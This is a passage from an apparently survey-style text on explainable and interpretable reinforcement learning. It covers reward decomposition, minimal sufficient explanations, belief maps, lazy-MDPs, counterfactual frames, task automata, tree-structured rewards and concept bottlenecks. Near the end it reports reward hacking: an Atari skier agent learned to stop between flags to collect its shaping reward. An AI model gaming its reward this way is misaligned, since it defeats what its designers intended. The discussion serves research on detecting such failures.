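All the components therefore use the same next action, whereas each component in HRA uses the one with the highest value for that component. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that their components converge to the correct values for the optimal policy if the program stores the values in a table and meets the usual conditions for Q-learning, such as repeatedly trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

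They also tested a third method based on SARSA, an algorithm that learns the values of the policy used during training. That policy includes random exploratory moves, so the components can reflect accidents that the trained agent would not have.

Their first test used a gridworld small enough for them to calculate the true components. Their own method and the SARSA version both matched these closely, but HRA did not. When the HRA agent was directly below the treasure, it kept walking into the adjacent wall until the episode ended. The components revealed the reason, which the total Q-values would have hidden, because they included an extra reward for gold for every action except the one that reached the treasure. Taking the treasure ended the game, while any other move seemed to leave time to collect both the gold and the treasure.

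The second test used Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it gently on a pad. Designers add small "shaping" rewards to guide learning, such as for getting closer to the pad. The decomposition showed that these rewards determined nearly all of the trained agent's choices, even close to the ground, where one would expect the penalty for crashing to matter most. It also revealed an error in the HRA agent that a single total would have hidden. Some components that stood for penalties had large positive values, although penalties can never be positive. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training it had pushed some values slightly above zero, and later updates amplified them.

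### The smallest sufficient reason

With ten or more reward types, a full list of differences is tedious to read, and most of it may not matter. A minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) gives only the few differences that decide the comparison. Let d be the total size of the negative differences, which count against the chosen action. The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is greater than d. A program can find it by adding positive differences, largest first, until the sum passes d.

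Suppose an agent on a different grid prefers one move to another, with these differences: gold +6, treasure +1, cliff −2 and monster −3. The disadvantages total 5 and gold alone is worth 6, so MSX⁺ contains only gold. The treasure is also an advantage, but the agent would make the same choice without it.

Juozapaitis and colleagues add a second part, MSX⁻, to show why every reason in MSX⁺ is necessary. If v is the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member, MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size is greater than v, with larger disadvantages preferred in a tie. In the example, removing gold leaves nothing, so v is 0 and either disadvantage would be enough. The monster is the larger one, so it is chosen, and the full explanation is "gold, in spite of the monster".

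The second part is more informative when one advantage isn't enough. If the gold were worth +4 and the treasure +3, with the disadvantages still totaling 5, MSX⁺ would need both advantages. Removing the treasure would leave v = 4. The monster's 3 would not exceed that, so MSX⁻ would have to include the cliff as well. The treasure would be a necessary reason because the monster and the cliff together outweigh the gold.

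When no difference is negative, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, because the chosen action is at least as good in every respect. Taken literally, though, their formula would still require one positive reason, since the sum must be greater than zero.

The length of these explanations depends on the task. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, an earlier paper from the same group (Erwig, Fern and colleagues), used a grid with fruit to collect and random lightning strikes. Each fruit had its own reward type, and there were nine types in all. In one state, the agent needed three fruits to justify going right instead of up, with advantages of 0.22 against disadvantages of 0.20. One fruit was enough to justify going right instead of left, with an advantage of 0.14 against disadvantages of about 0.12. A single reward type was enough in the vast majority of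 comparisons between two actions. Comparing only two actions at a time helps keep explanations short, because justifying an action against every alternative at once may require a different reason for each.

An MSX proves that the agent's value estimates favour the action, but it can be valid even when those estimates are wrong. For example, the HRA agent at the wall could have produced a valid MSX based on gold that it would never collect.

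### Predicted features

Reward decomposition needs a reward that has parts, so it can't be applied to a strategy game where the agent only gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, instead let the designer choose what the agent should forecast. The designer supplies a list of features, F, with obvious meanings that a program can measure at every step, such as fuel use or damage to a base.

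The agent's network then has two parts. The first predicts, for each action, the discounted total of every feature over the future. Lin and colleagues write these predictions as Q_F(s, a). The second part, the combining function C, turns them into a Q-value:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

The Q-value depends on the state only through the predictions, so the agent can't prefer one action to another unless their predicted futures differ. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward types and C adds them up.

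The definition is circular because the predictions describe what will happen under the agent's policy, and the policy depends on the predictions. Lin and colleagues train both parts at once from recorded moves. For each move, the program finds the action a′ that currently looks best in the next state s′. It adjusts the first part towards F + γQ_F(s′, a′) and the second towards r + βQ(s′, a′), where β is the discount factor for rewards. The second adjustment doesn't change the first part, so training on the reward can't turn a prediction of fuel use into some other quantity that is useful for choosing actions.

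If C is a weighted sum, the explanation is easy to calculate, because each feature contributes its weight times the difference between its predictions for the two actions. These contributions add up to the difference in Q-value, a property Lin and colleagues call soundness. Many tasks need a more complicated C, in which the importance of one feature depends on another. For these tasks, they adapt integrated gradients, a method from image recognition. It averages each feature's influence on C along a straight line from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one.

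Suppose C multiplies the number of soldiers by the number of turns they survive. The rejected action gives 1 soldier for 2 turns, a value of 2, and the chosen action gives 3 soldiers for 4 turns, a value of 12. The influence of an extra soldier is the number of turns, which averages 3 along the line between the two actions. The influence of an extra turn is the number of soldiers, which averages 2. Both features rise by 2, so the soldiers contribute 3 × 2 = 6 and the turns 2 × 2 = 4, which add up to 10, the difference between the two values. Using the influences at the start of the line would give a total of 6, and using those at the end would give 14, so neither would match the difference. The program can then pick out a minimal sufficient explanation from the contributions of 6 and 4, as before.

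Lin and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander, on balancing a pole on a moving cart, and on Tug of War, a game they built in StarCraft 2. In Tug of War, each player buys buildings that send soldiers along two lanes, and wins by destroying an enemy base. The main agent used 17 features: the damage to each of four bases by each of three types of soldier, and five ways the game could end. On the first two tasks, the agents eventually performed as well as standard ones. In Tug of War, the 17-feature agent won nearly every game. A network with the same narrow structure consistently failed to learn when it had no features to predict.

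Some explanations exposed the agents' mistakes. With the cart near the right edge of the track, the agent pushed left, and the explanation cited the edge. When Lin and colleagues mirrored the situation, placing the cart near the left edge, the agent still pushed left, but now mainly because of the pole's angle. It had evidently not learned that the left edge was dangerous too. In a lost game of Tug of War, the agent barely defended its bottom lane against a large attack. The explanation showed that it was saving money to attack in the top lane, which it predicted would be more beneficial than defending the bottom lane. Its training opponent had never beaten it with an attack like the one on the bottom lane.

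Someone has to choose the features, and an explanation can include only those. Lin and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that a simulator or task description often provides suitable features, and that without them an explanation has to use pictures of the input, such as saliency maps.

### Expected visits

Yau and colleagues want an explanation to show which states the agent expects to pass through. They argue that nobody can recover these states from the Q-values after training, and give a small example. An agent starts at a junction with two branches. On each branch it makes one more choice, which earns either 2 or 1, and there is no discounting. Both branches are worth 2 if the agent then chooses well, so the value at the start is 2 whichever branch it intends to take.

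The same thing happens without a tie. In the gridworld, "up" has a Q-value of 2 because the gold is one move away, but a reward of 2.22 two moves away would give the same Q-value.

Yau and colleagues prove that the values alone are not enough to provide explanations of this kind, but this doesn't establish their broader conclusion that post hoc methods can't provide them. An analyst who also has a simulator can run the trained agent and record where it goes. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (van der Waa et al., 2018) does this for two policies. When a user asks why the agent didn't take some other route, the program raises the values of the actions on that route just enough for the agent to choose them. It then simulates the original and altered policies so that the user can compare the results.

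Yau and colleagues object that a simulation shows what the agent does now, not the experience that shaped its values. The two can differ because of chance, biased training, or differences between the simulator and the training environment. They trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded games. It stopped drawing cards too early, and their method showed that its values gave too much weight to going bust, which a simulation of future games would not have shown.

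Their solution is to keep a second record during training, which they call a belief map. For each action in each state, the map H(s, a) lists every combination of state and action in the task, with the discounted number of times the agent can expect to reach it. The program updates the map whenever it updates the Q-value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

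Here α is the learning rate, a\* is the best action in the next state, and 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The two rules differ only in that one counts rewards and the other counts visits. If both records start at zero, multiplying every expected visit by its reward and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value at every stage of training.

In the gridworld, the finished map for "right" would contain 0.162 for being caught by the monster (a probability of 0.2, discounted twice) and 0.525 for reaching the treasure (0.8, discounted four times). Multiplying these by −10 and 10 gives −1.62 and 5.25, the same components as before. The map also contains figures for the corridor squares in between, which don't appear in a reward decomposition because they earn nothing. The map shows where the agent expects to go, although Bekkemoen summarises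 the method as explaining how long the agent will take to finish an episode.

Yau and colleagues' clearest pictures come from Taxi, in which a car on a grid fetches a passenger and drives to a destination. Early in a trip, the map shows several possible routes laid over one another, and these narrow to one as the car proceeds. Subtracting the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one compares the two actions. In one case, the two maps showed different routes of equal value, so the ambiguity described in the proof also occurred in a real agent. In another, the second-best action would have left the car stuck.

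The agent chooses actions by their Q-values, as an ordinary agent does, without using the map. The map accurately explains the Q-values only because both are updated by the same rule. This accuracy is no longer guaranteed with neural networks, which start from random weights, though Yau and colleagues still found the maps informative. The size of the maps is a bigger obstacle. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so it needs 3,000 Q-values, but a full set of maps would need 9 million entries. Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of single states.

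### Outcomes by date

A Q-value can also be divided by time, with a separate figure for each future step. For "right" in the gridworld, the expected reward is 0 on the first two moves, −2 on the third, 0 on the fourth and +8 on the fifth. Their discounted sum is again 3.63. A person can see from the list that the danger comes before the gain, which the reward components don't show. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) applies this idea to trained estimates, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) applies it to policies.

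These divisions can be combined. A program could record the expected reward of each type at each step or, as Yau and colleagues propose, in each state. But each further division makes the explanation longer, and the program would then have to select a minimal sufficient explanation from hundreds of entries.

### Announcing the next moves

Someone working next to a robot may care more about where its arm will be in two seconds than about its reasons. In his review, Bekkemoen uses the category "intended behaviour" for methods that show what an agent will do next. Some show the plan as a picture, such as a group of self-driving systems that draw the car's planned route on a bird's-eye view of the road.

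*Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2017) instead presents a method for explaining behavior in words taken from the agent's training. In interactive reinforcement learning, an expert speeds up training by giving the agent instructions, such as "go left". The agent later reuses these instructions to describe what it is about to do. The method has four steps.

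1. From the training records, the program selects the episodes with the highest total reward. For each moment in them, it calculates how the state changed over the next n steps.
2. It sorts these changes into clusters of similar movements.
3. It labels each cluster with the average of the instructions that the expert was giving at the time, rescaled so that the labels cover the full range.
4. To explain the agent's current behaviour, it simulates the next n steps under the current policy, finds the cluster that matches the resulting change, and displays that cluster's label.

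The program infers what the expert's instructions mean by assuming that an agent with a high score was probably following them. Fukuchi and colleagues tested this assumption in a version of Lunar Lander with a movable landing pad. The rocket's movements matched the instructions more often in the best quarter of episodes, especially for the less skilled of two agents.

The three instructions were −1 for left, 0 for straight down and +1 for right. Because the labels are averages, the eight clusters also produced values in between, so the agent could indicate a slight drift as well as a full turn. But the clusters were unevenly distributed and captured movements to the right in more detail. When the rocket drifted gently left, the label stayed close to 0, so people who relied on it expected a vertical descent.

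The simulation ran 60 steps ahead on the game's own physics engine, so its predictions were never wrong. A robot in a kitchen would first have to learn a model of the kitchen, and Fukuchi and colleagues acknowledge that prediction in complex surroundings is still difficult. They present the method as suitable for an agent that is still learning, because the simulation always uses the latest policy. Bekkemoen disagrees, saying the method fails once the policy changes. Both are partly right, because the simulated movement would be up to date but the clusters and their labels would still come from old episodes.

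### Moments that matter

Over a long game, an agent makes thousands of choices, most of which hardly affect the result. To find the ones that matter, *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) adds a lazy action, which lets a fixed default policy choose the move. The default can be as simple as moving at random. The agent receives a penalty η (eta) whenever it picks any other action, so it learns to take control only where its own choice is worth more than the penalty. A viewer can then identify the important states by seeing where the agent takes control.

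The rule for the best policy has an exact form. The lazy-gap of a state is the value of the best action minus the average value of the actions that the default policy would take:

G(s) = max Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) under the default policy

The agent should take control if G(s) is greater than η and be lazy otherwise. The Q-values in G(s) include future penalties, but the gridworld's ordinary Q-values roughly illustrate the rule with a random default. At the starting square, the four moves are worth 3.63, 3.27, 2 and −10. Their average is −0.28, so the lazy-gap is 3.9. One square into the corridor, where a random move can at worst waste time, the gap is 0.39. With a penalty of η = 1, the agent would take control at the start, next to the cliff, and let the random default act in the first stretch of the corridor.

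A simpler measure of importance, the difference between the best and second-best actions, gives 0.36 at the start and 0.40 in the corridor. It does not detect the cliff, because bumping into the wall is nearly as good as going right. Jacq and colleagues found a similar weakness in a game where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The simpler measure gave equal weight to every state on the best route, while the lazy-gap picked out the key, the doorways and the treasure.

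The designer can adjust the penalty to filter the states in which the agent takes control. As Jacq and colleagues raised it in the key game, the agent took control in fewer and fewer states, until it acted only to get from room to room and to reach the treasure. They derive formulas for the penalty below which the agent never hands over control and the penalty above which it never takes control.

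Lazy agents also learned to play Atari games, with random moves as the default. In Breakout, the agent took control just before the ball came back to the paddle. In Bowling, it took control to aim and gave up control once the ball was rolling, when its actions no longer had any effect. The agents could still play well. In Gravitar, one scored almost as much as a standard agent while choosing fewer than 10% of its moves, and in Zaxxon another reached 80% of the standard score while choosing less than 30% of its moves. In Frostbite, an agent with a low penalty scored about twice as much as the standard one, perhaps because the random moves helped it to explore. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

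Which states count as important in this sense always depends on the default policy. Jacq and colleagues demonstrate this with a grid of rivers and slippery bridges, where the default policy is perfect on land and random on the bridges, and the agent takes control only on the bridges. Bekkemoen describes the default as a policy trained on the original task, but in most of the experiments it is random. This makes the states where the agent takes control easier to interpret, because they are the ones where acting at random would hurt performance.

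Marking a state as critical doesn't explain why it is critical. Jacq and colleagues say their method offers a kind of interpretability "different from explanations", because it doesn't answer "why" questions. A viewer of the Breakout agent sees that the moment before the ball lands is critical, but has to work out the reason.

### Altered situations

An explanation can also show a slightly different situation in which the agent would act differently, such as the gridworld with the treasure farther away. Such a change is easy to find when the state is a short list of positions. When the state is a video frame, almost any random change to the pixels produces noise, so the program has to learn what a plausible frame looks like.

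*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson et al., 2021) presents a system that generates altered frames for Atari agents. The aim is to change the frame as little as possible while making the agent choose a different action, which the user names. The system needs several networks in addition to the agent.

An encoder compresses the frame into a short code, and a generator redraws the frame from that code and the agent's probabilities for each action. Trained alone, these two networks would probably put everything into the code and ignore the probabilities. A third network, the discriminator, therefore learns to predict the agent's action from the code, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. The code then keeps the parts of the scene that have little to do with the action, such as the background, and the generator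 has to draw the rest from the probabilities.

To answer a question, the program searches near the agent's internal representation of the current frame for one that would lead to the requested action. It combines the new action probabilities with the unchanged code, and the generator draws the result. For example, if the user asks why a ship didn't fire, the altered frame might show an enemy directly above the ship. The user still has to compare the two frames and decide which difference mattered.

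This system works on an already trained agent without changing it, so it is post hoc by Bekkemoen's definition, although he lists it with the intrinsic methods. A method by Yang and colleagues, which he lists in the same group, fits his definition of intrinsic better. It compresses the state into a few separate dimensions that people can interpret, and the policy uses these to choose actions. A researcher can change one dimension at a time, see whether the action changes, and have the network generate the corresponding frame.

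Bekkemoen considers realism the main difficulty for all such methods. A generator may produce a frame that could never occur in the game, and the agent's response to it reveals little about how the agent plays. When the frames are realistic, people can study interesting cases without running many simulations to find them.

A counterfactual that only changes the agent's action also leaves out the consequences, and Olson and colleagues do not aim to explain long-term effects. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) adds consequences to the explanation. Its network learns a single code for the observation and for outcome variables, which describe how the agent's behaviour turns out. The program can then search for a similar situation with a different outcome, either by adjusting the code step by step or by blending it with the code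 of another case from a stored pool.

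## Readable representations: abstract states, subtasks, rewards and concepts

A generated explanation may not match the decision it explains. Kim and colleagues, for example, could have removed the text network from their driving model without changing how the car drove. Readable representations avoid this problem, at least for the part of the agent that is readable. If an agent looks up its next subtask in a chart, a person can read the same chart instead of relying on a separate explanation that might disagree with it.

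Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, define interpretability as a passive quality of the model itself. They describe explainability as active, because an analyst applies an outside method, usually after training, to find out why the model behaves as it does. They borrow two tests of interpretability from earlier work. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its calculations, and decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense. The type of model alone doesn't determine whether it passes these tests. A very deep decision tree isn't simulatable, a neural network with only a few hidden units may be, and a simple formula isn't decomposable if its inputs are obscure.

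A whole reinforcement learning system would rarely pass either test, so Glanois and colleagues apply them separately to the inputs, the model of transitions and rewards, and the policy. An interpretable agent's entire policy is readable, whereas most of the agents below have one readable component and a neural network elsewhere. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that making everything explainable at once is currently too difficult, so researchers work on the agent, the reward, the state or the task. Accepting an opaque part lets a designer tackle images and long tasks that a small decision tree could not handle, but the guarantee of faithfulness then covers only the readable component.

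### Merging states

A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns every state s to an abstract state φ(s), with fewer abstract states than states. The policy then depends on the state only through its abstract state:

π(s) = π̄(φ(s))

All states that share an abstract state therefore get the same action, and a person can read the policy π̄ as a list with one line per abstract state.

It is hard to decide which states to merge. In the gridworld, "right" is the best move on the starting square and on each of the four corridor squares before the treasure. Merging all five leaves the policy unchanged but hides the monster's effect on their values. These are 3.63, 4.03, 4.48, 9 and 10, and they jump from 4.48 to 9 where the agent gets past the monster. Splitting the corridor there gives two regions with the same best action but very different values.

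Even the better division loses information. On two of the three squares before the monster, the agent can't be caught on its next move, while on the third it has a one in five chance of being caught. The region alone doesn't determine what happens next, so the Markov property no longer holds. There are formal criteria for merging states without harming the best policy, but they require the transition function, which a learning agent normally doesn't have.

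Bekkemoen lists three studies of this kind. Bougie and Ichise create rules to group states, which lets the agent update several Q-values at once and learn from less data. Zhang and colleagues search recorded healthcare data for "decision points", where similar patients received different treatments, and build abstract states from them. The third study makes its abstract states the easiest to recognise.

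### A policy made of examples

A printed guide to the Rubik's cube shows a number of positions and a move for each. A person who is stuck finds the position that matches their cube and makes the move. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, train robots to follow a guide of this sort. The policy is a short list of example states, each with an action, and the robot blends the actions of the examples that its current state resembles. Example k has the weight

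w_k(s) = c_k × exp(−τ × d_k²)

where d_k is the distance between the current state and the example, c_k is a learned measure of the example's importance, and τ is a constant that controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The action is then

a(s) = Σ w_k a_k / (1 + Σ w_k)

with some random variation added for exploration. The 1 in the denominator stands for a default action, which is to do nothing.

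Suppose a cart on a track has two examples: at position −1, push right with force 1, and at position +1, push left with force 1. Let τ be 1 and both values of c be 5. At position 0.5, the weights are 0.53 and 3.89, so the action is (0.53 − 3.89) / 5.42, or a push to the left of about 0.62. At position 4, both weights are almost zero, so the push is too. A person can also tell from a total weight near zero that the state is unlike any of the examples.

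Akrour and colleagues require each example to be a state that the robot has visited. Gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting numbers in machine learning, could move the examples anywhere. If the states were photographs taken from a car, it would soon make them unrecognisable. So the program tries swapping examples on alternate rounds of training. It tends to discard the ones that contribute least and to propose visited states far from the current examples. It favours lists in which each visited state is close to only one example, and it rejects any swap that would change the policy too much in one step.

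A simulated four-legged robot, whose state consists of 28 numbers, learned to walk with only ten examples. Its policy has 378 adjustable parameters, compared with 6,544 for a neural network. For a one-legged hopping robot, three of the ten examples produced most of the movement. One pushes off, one rotates the ankle so that the foot is parallel to the floor, and one handles the landing. Akrour and colleagues understood these roles best from short animations, in which they placed the robot in an example's state and ran that example's action for five steps. But when they allowed only three examples from the start, the robot could at most stay upright, so they had to train with more and prune the surplus by hand.

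The readable policy performed somewhat worse. With the longest lists tested, of 20 or 40 examples, the agent beat one standard neural-network method on five of seven tasks and another on two. With lists short enough to inspect easily, both neural-network methods did better on every task. A two-legged walker never learned to walk, even with 40 examples.

The researchers also tested the restriction to real states by removing it and letting gradient descent choose the examples. With an extra constraint to keep the robots exploring, at least one of the two standard methods then outperformed the original on every robot. But some of the new examples showed robots colliding with themselves or in unnatural positions, and the researchers could no longer relate the examples to the way the robot moved. The policy had the same form in both cases, so its readability depended on where the examples came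 from.

The comparison relies on the researchers' own judgement of which policies they could understand. The method also needs a meaningful measure of distance. Straight-line distance works for joint angles and speeds, but two photographs of the same street can differ in nearly every pixel. Akrour and colleagues leave images to future work.

### Learning the order of subtasks

Abstract states convey little about a task where the order of events matters. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a rope, climb down another ladder and jump over a skull to reach a key, which earns the first reward, 100 points. Opening a door with the key earns 300 more. An ordinary deep Q-network scores no points in this game.

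*DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) works out the order itself and stores it as an automaton, a chart of numbered states connected by labelled arrows. An image segmentation system first divides the screen into objects. Whenever the player's character overlaps an object, the program records that object's label, and the resulting list is a trace.

The program then looks for the smallest automaton that fits the trace, trying one state, then two, and so on. An automaton fits if it can follow the whole trace and doesn't allow any run of l labels that doesn't occur in the trace. The number l controls how strict this test is. Suppose the agent goes down a ladder, takes a key, goes back up the ladder and opens a door, which gives the trace "ladder, key, ladder, door".

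With l = 2, the only permitted pairs are ladder–key, key–ladder and ladder–door. An automaton with one state would allow every pair, so it doesn't fit. Nothing may follow the door, so the door must lead to a final state of its own. With two states, that leaves one state for everything else, which would allow ladder–ladder. Three states are enough. The ladder leads from state 1 to state 2, the key leads from state 2 back to state 1, and the door leads from state 2 to state 3.

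This automaton is compact but misleading. It has a path from the ladder straight to the door, so a reader would conclude that the key was optional. With l = 3, the program rejects this automaton because it allows the sequence key–ladder–key, and the smallest automaton that fits has five states.

| Automaton state | Situation | Next label | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the start | Ladder | 2 |
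| 2 | On the ladder without the key | Key | 3 |
| 3 | Holding the key | Ladder | 4 |
| 4 | On the ladder with the key | Door | 5 |
| 5 | Door open | None | None |

A larger l gives a more exact automaton but takes longer to compute, and Hasanbeig and colleagues chose l = 2 for their tasks. To save time, they also cut long traces into overlapping segments of three labels and process each distinct segment only once.

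Every automaton state has its own neural network, which estimates Q-values for the basic moves of the game. The program switches networks when a new label takes it to a new automaton state. In the example, the character is on the ladder in both states 2 and 4, but it has to go down in one and up in the other, and with separate networks neither has to remember whether the agent has the key. If a move takes the agent from automaton state i to automaton state j, the program adjusts the estimate in network i towards a target from network j:

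Q_i(s, a) → r + γ max Q_j(s′, a′)

The value of opening the door therefore passes back from one network to the previous one until it reaches the start.

None of this helps an agent that never finds the key, so the program adds a small reward whenever the agent touches an object for the first time in an attempt. When new objects lengthen the trace, the program extends the automaton to fit it.

In Montezuma's Revenge, Hasanbeig and colleagues report that DeepSynth needed about two orders of magnitude fewer training iterations than existing approaches. One existing method took 2 million steps to find the door, and two others took 100 million and 200 million. Without the reward for new objects, the DeepSynth agent never scored, so the automaton alone doesn't explain the result. They also compared DeepSynth with a deep Q-network on 22 smaller tasks. The Q-network ran out of time on ten of them,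 all of which required several steps in sequence. On the other twelve, it learned as quickly as DeepSynth in six and more slowly in six.

The researchers could also see from the automaton that the agent had found a shortcut to the key, jumping directly to the rope without using the middle ladder. They point out that this isn't obvious even to a human player. On the smaller tasks, the automaton never had more than seven states, though in five of them it had more states than the task needed. The agent learns to ignore unnecessary routes, but a reader still has to work out which ones they are.

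### Writing the plan in advance

While DeepSynth discovers its chart from experience, *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) has a human expert write the rules of the task in a logical language. One rule might be that if the agent is where the key is, picking up the key causes the agent to hold it. A separate system, trained beforehand, checks which of the facts in these rules are true in the current image.

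1. A planner uses the rules to find a sequence of subtasks with a higher estimated total reward than the previous plan.
2. For each subtask in the plan, a controller based on a neural network practises the basic moves.
3. A meta-controller measures how reliably the controllers succeed, turns the results into an estimated reward for each subtask, and passes these estimates to the planner.

The planner starts with very optimistic estimates for subtasks that the agent hasn't tried, so it includes them in new plans. If a controller keeps failing, the estimate for its subtask falls and the planner looks for another route. Lyu and colleagues prove that the plan becomes optimal if the meta-controller's estimates converge. They tested the system on Montezuma's Revenge and Taxi, and report that it learned from less data than earlier approaches.

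A plan in the expert's vocabulary is readable from the start of training. DeepSynth's automaton is readable only after someone names the objects, because the program would work just as well with labels such as "object 1" and "object 2". However, the expert's rules limit what the planner can propose. It could not have planned the jump to the rope unless those rules had allowed for it. Lyu and colleagues argue that rough rules are enough, since learning corrects the estimates, and that the same rules about going to places, picking things up and using them apply to many tasks, including Taxi and Montezuma's Revenge.

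Both systems explain why the agent is heading for the ladder, but not why it jumped a moment earlier than expected. Bekkemoen makes this criticism of task decomposition in general, adding that it matters most when the small movements don't match human intuition. He also describes a driving system by Gangopadhyay and colleagues whose upper level is a structured program that can overrule the learned policies below it for safety. This gives a person some protection against movements that nobody can explain.

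### Rewards in the form of a tree

A readable reward function shows what the agent's training encourages. Designers usually write reward functions by hand, but they can also infer them from people's preferences between pairs of recorded behaviours. Most researchers who do this store the result in a neural network. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) store it in a decision tree instead. Each branch tests one number, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 5.84, and each leaf gives a reward.

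1. It shows a person two episodes and records how strongly they prefer one to the other.
2. From many such comparisons, it estimates a score for each whole episode.
3. It divides each episode's score equally among its time steps. The reward at a leaf is the average share of all the steps that fall there.
4. It splits leaves wherever this makes the rewards fit the scores better, then prunes the tree, with a penalty for every leaf.

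It then chooses new pairs for the person to compare, favouring episodes that may be very good but whose scores are still uncertain.

The equal division in the third step is a guess, because a preference for a whole episode doesn't show which moment earned it. For example, suppose two episodes have ten steps each. The good one has a score of 10, so each step is credited with 1, and it spends six steps far from the goal and four near it. The bad one has a score of 0 and stays far away throughout. The leaf for "near" gets a reward of 4/4, or 1. The leaf for "far" gets 6/16, or 0.375, because six of its sixteen steps came from the good episode. Being far from the goal earns a reward here only because successful episodes have to start there.

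Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four tasks with about 600 comparisons each, which take a person roughly an hour. When a program made the comparisons using the task's original reward function, agents trained on the tree matched an ordinary agent on two tasks and came close on the other two. When 62 people made the comparisons, agents did only slightly worse at landing a rocket and balancing a pendulum, but they failed to learn the intended behaviour in a maze and in RoboCar, where a car has to drive to a goal in a random position.

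The first branches of the RoboCar tree are sensible, giving the highest reward for being close to the goal and a smaller one for being fairly close. But further down, the tree penalises the car for leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and rewards it for facing away from the goal. In the recorded episodes, the car always started facing right and reached the goal most easily when the goal was straight ahead. Successful cars therefore rarely left the corridor, and the program wrongly treated staying in it as a cause of success.

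By the fiftieth episode, one of the agents had learned to avoid the penalties for leaving the corridor, and it explored little else after that. Two late episodes ranked in the top tenth by the learned reward. In one, the car reached the goal, and in the other it drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it. A list of the leaves that each episode visited revealed this difference, which the total reward would not have shown.

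When one person gave feedback throughout training instead, the timing of the feedback mattered. In the rocket task, the program stopped changing the tree after 100 episodes. That tree rewarded a low altitude at any speed, so the agent learned to come down fast and crash. Spreading the same amount of feedback over more of the training produced a tree that penalised descending faster than a certain speed, and the rocket landed softly.

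### Why a readable reward doesn't settle the behaviour

Bewley and Lecue's failures came from incorrect rewards, and readability helped to find the mistake. But a person can read a correct reward function and still not know what the agent will do, because its behaviour also depends on the transitions and on what it happened to try in training. The gridworld's rewards are clearly listed, yet the best policy goes right if the monster has a one in five chance of catching the agent, and up if the chance is one in two.

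Bekkemoen therefore warns that an interpretable reward doesn't prevent reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designer didn't intend. For example, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) wanted the skier in an Atari game to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a one-line reward formula based on its horizontal distance from the next two flags. The skier learned to stop between the flags and stay there. The researchers had to watch the agent to discover the problem, which they solved by adding a reward for speed.

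Readable rewards are more useful for finding out what people want. Bekkemoen describes how Bica and colleagues infer a reward function from the decisions of medical experts. The function is a weighted sum of expected outcomes, so a reader can compare how different organisations weigh them. In work by Tabrez and colleagues, a robot estimates its human partner's reward function and offers a correction if the partner has misunderstood the task.

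### Decisions through named concepts

The skier's reward was easy to write because the agent already represented flags and distances as separate numbers. Delfosse and colleagues build their agents from concept bottlenecks, layers in which every number has a name that people understand, and the agent decides from those numbers alone. In image recognition, a concept bottleneck usually describes properties of single objects, such as colour. A game-playing agent also needs to know how objects relate to one another, so Delfosse and colleagues use two such layers in a row.

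- An object detector turns the last few frames into a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a previous position, a size, a colour and sometimes an orientation.
- Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one of them. There is nothing to learn here, and a user can add or remove formulas.
- A decision tree chooses the action from the relations.

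Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error, so the researchers first train a small neural network to choose the actions and then fit a tree that imitates it. The tree replaces the network as the agent's policy, so any mistake in the imitation changes how the agent plays but doesn't make the explanation wrong. For one moment in the skiing game, the explanation is that the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

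A user can also guide the agent by removing concepts that shouldn't matter or by adding rewards based on the remaining ones. The table compares guided and unguided agents to a standard network that learns directly from images. Each score is an average over three training runs, and higher is better.

| Game | Concepts, no guidance | Concepts, with guidance | Network on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
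| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

The guided agent did better than the image network in seven games and worse in Boxing and Freeway. But the image network was a weak baseline. The same kind of network scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo on an older version of the games with the usual training settings. The concept agents also had an advantage, because they got a nearly perfect list of objects from the game's memory and didn't have to find them on the screen.

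### What the Pong agents were watching

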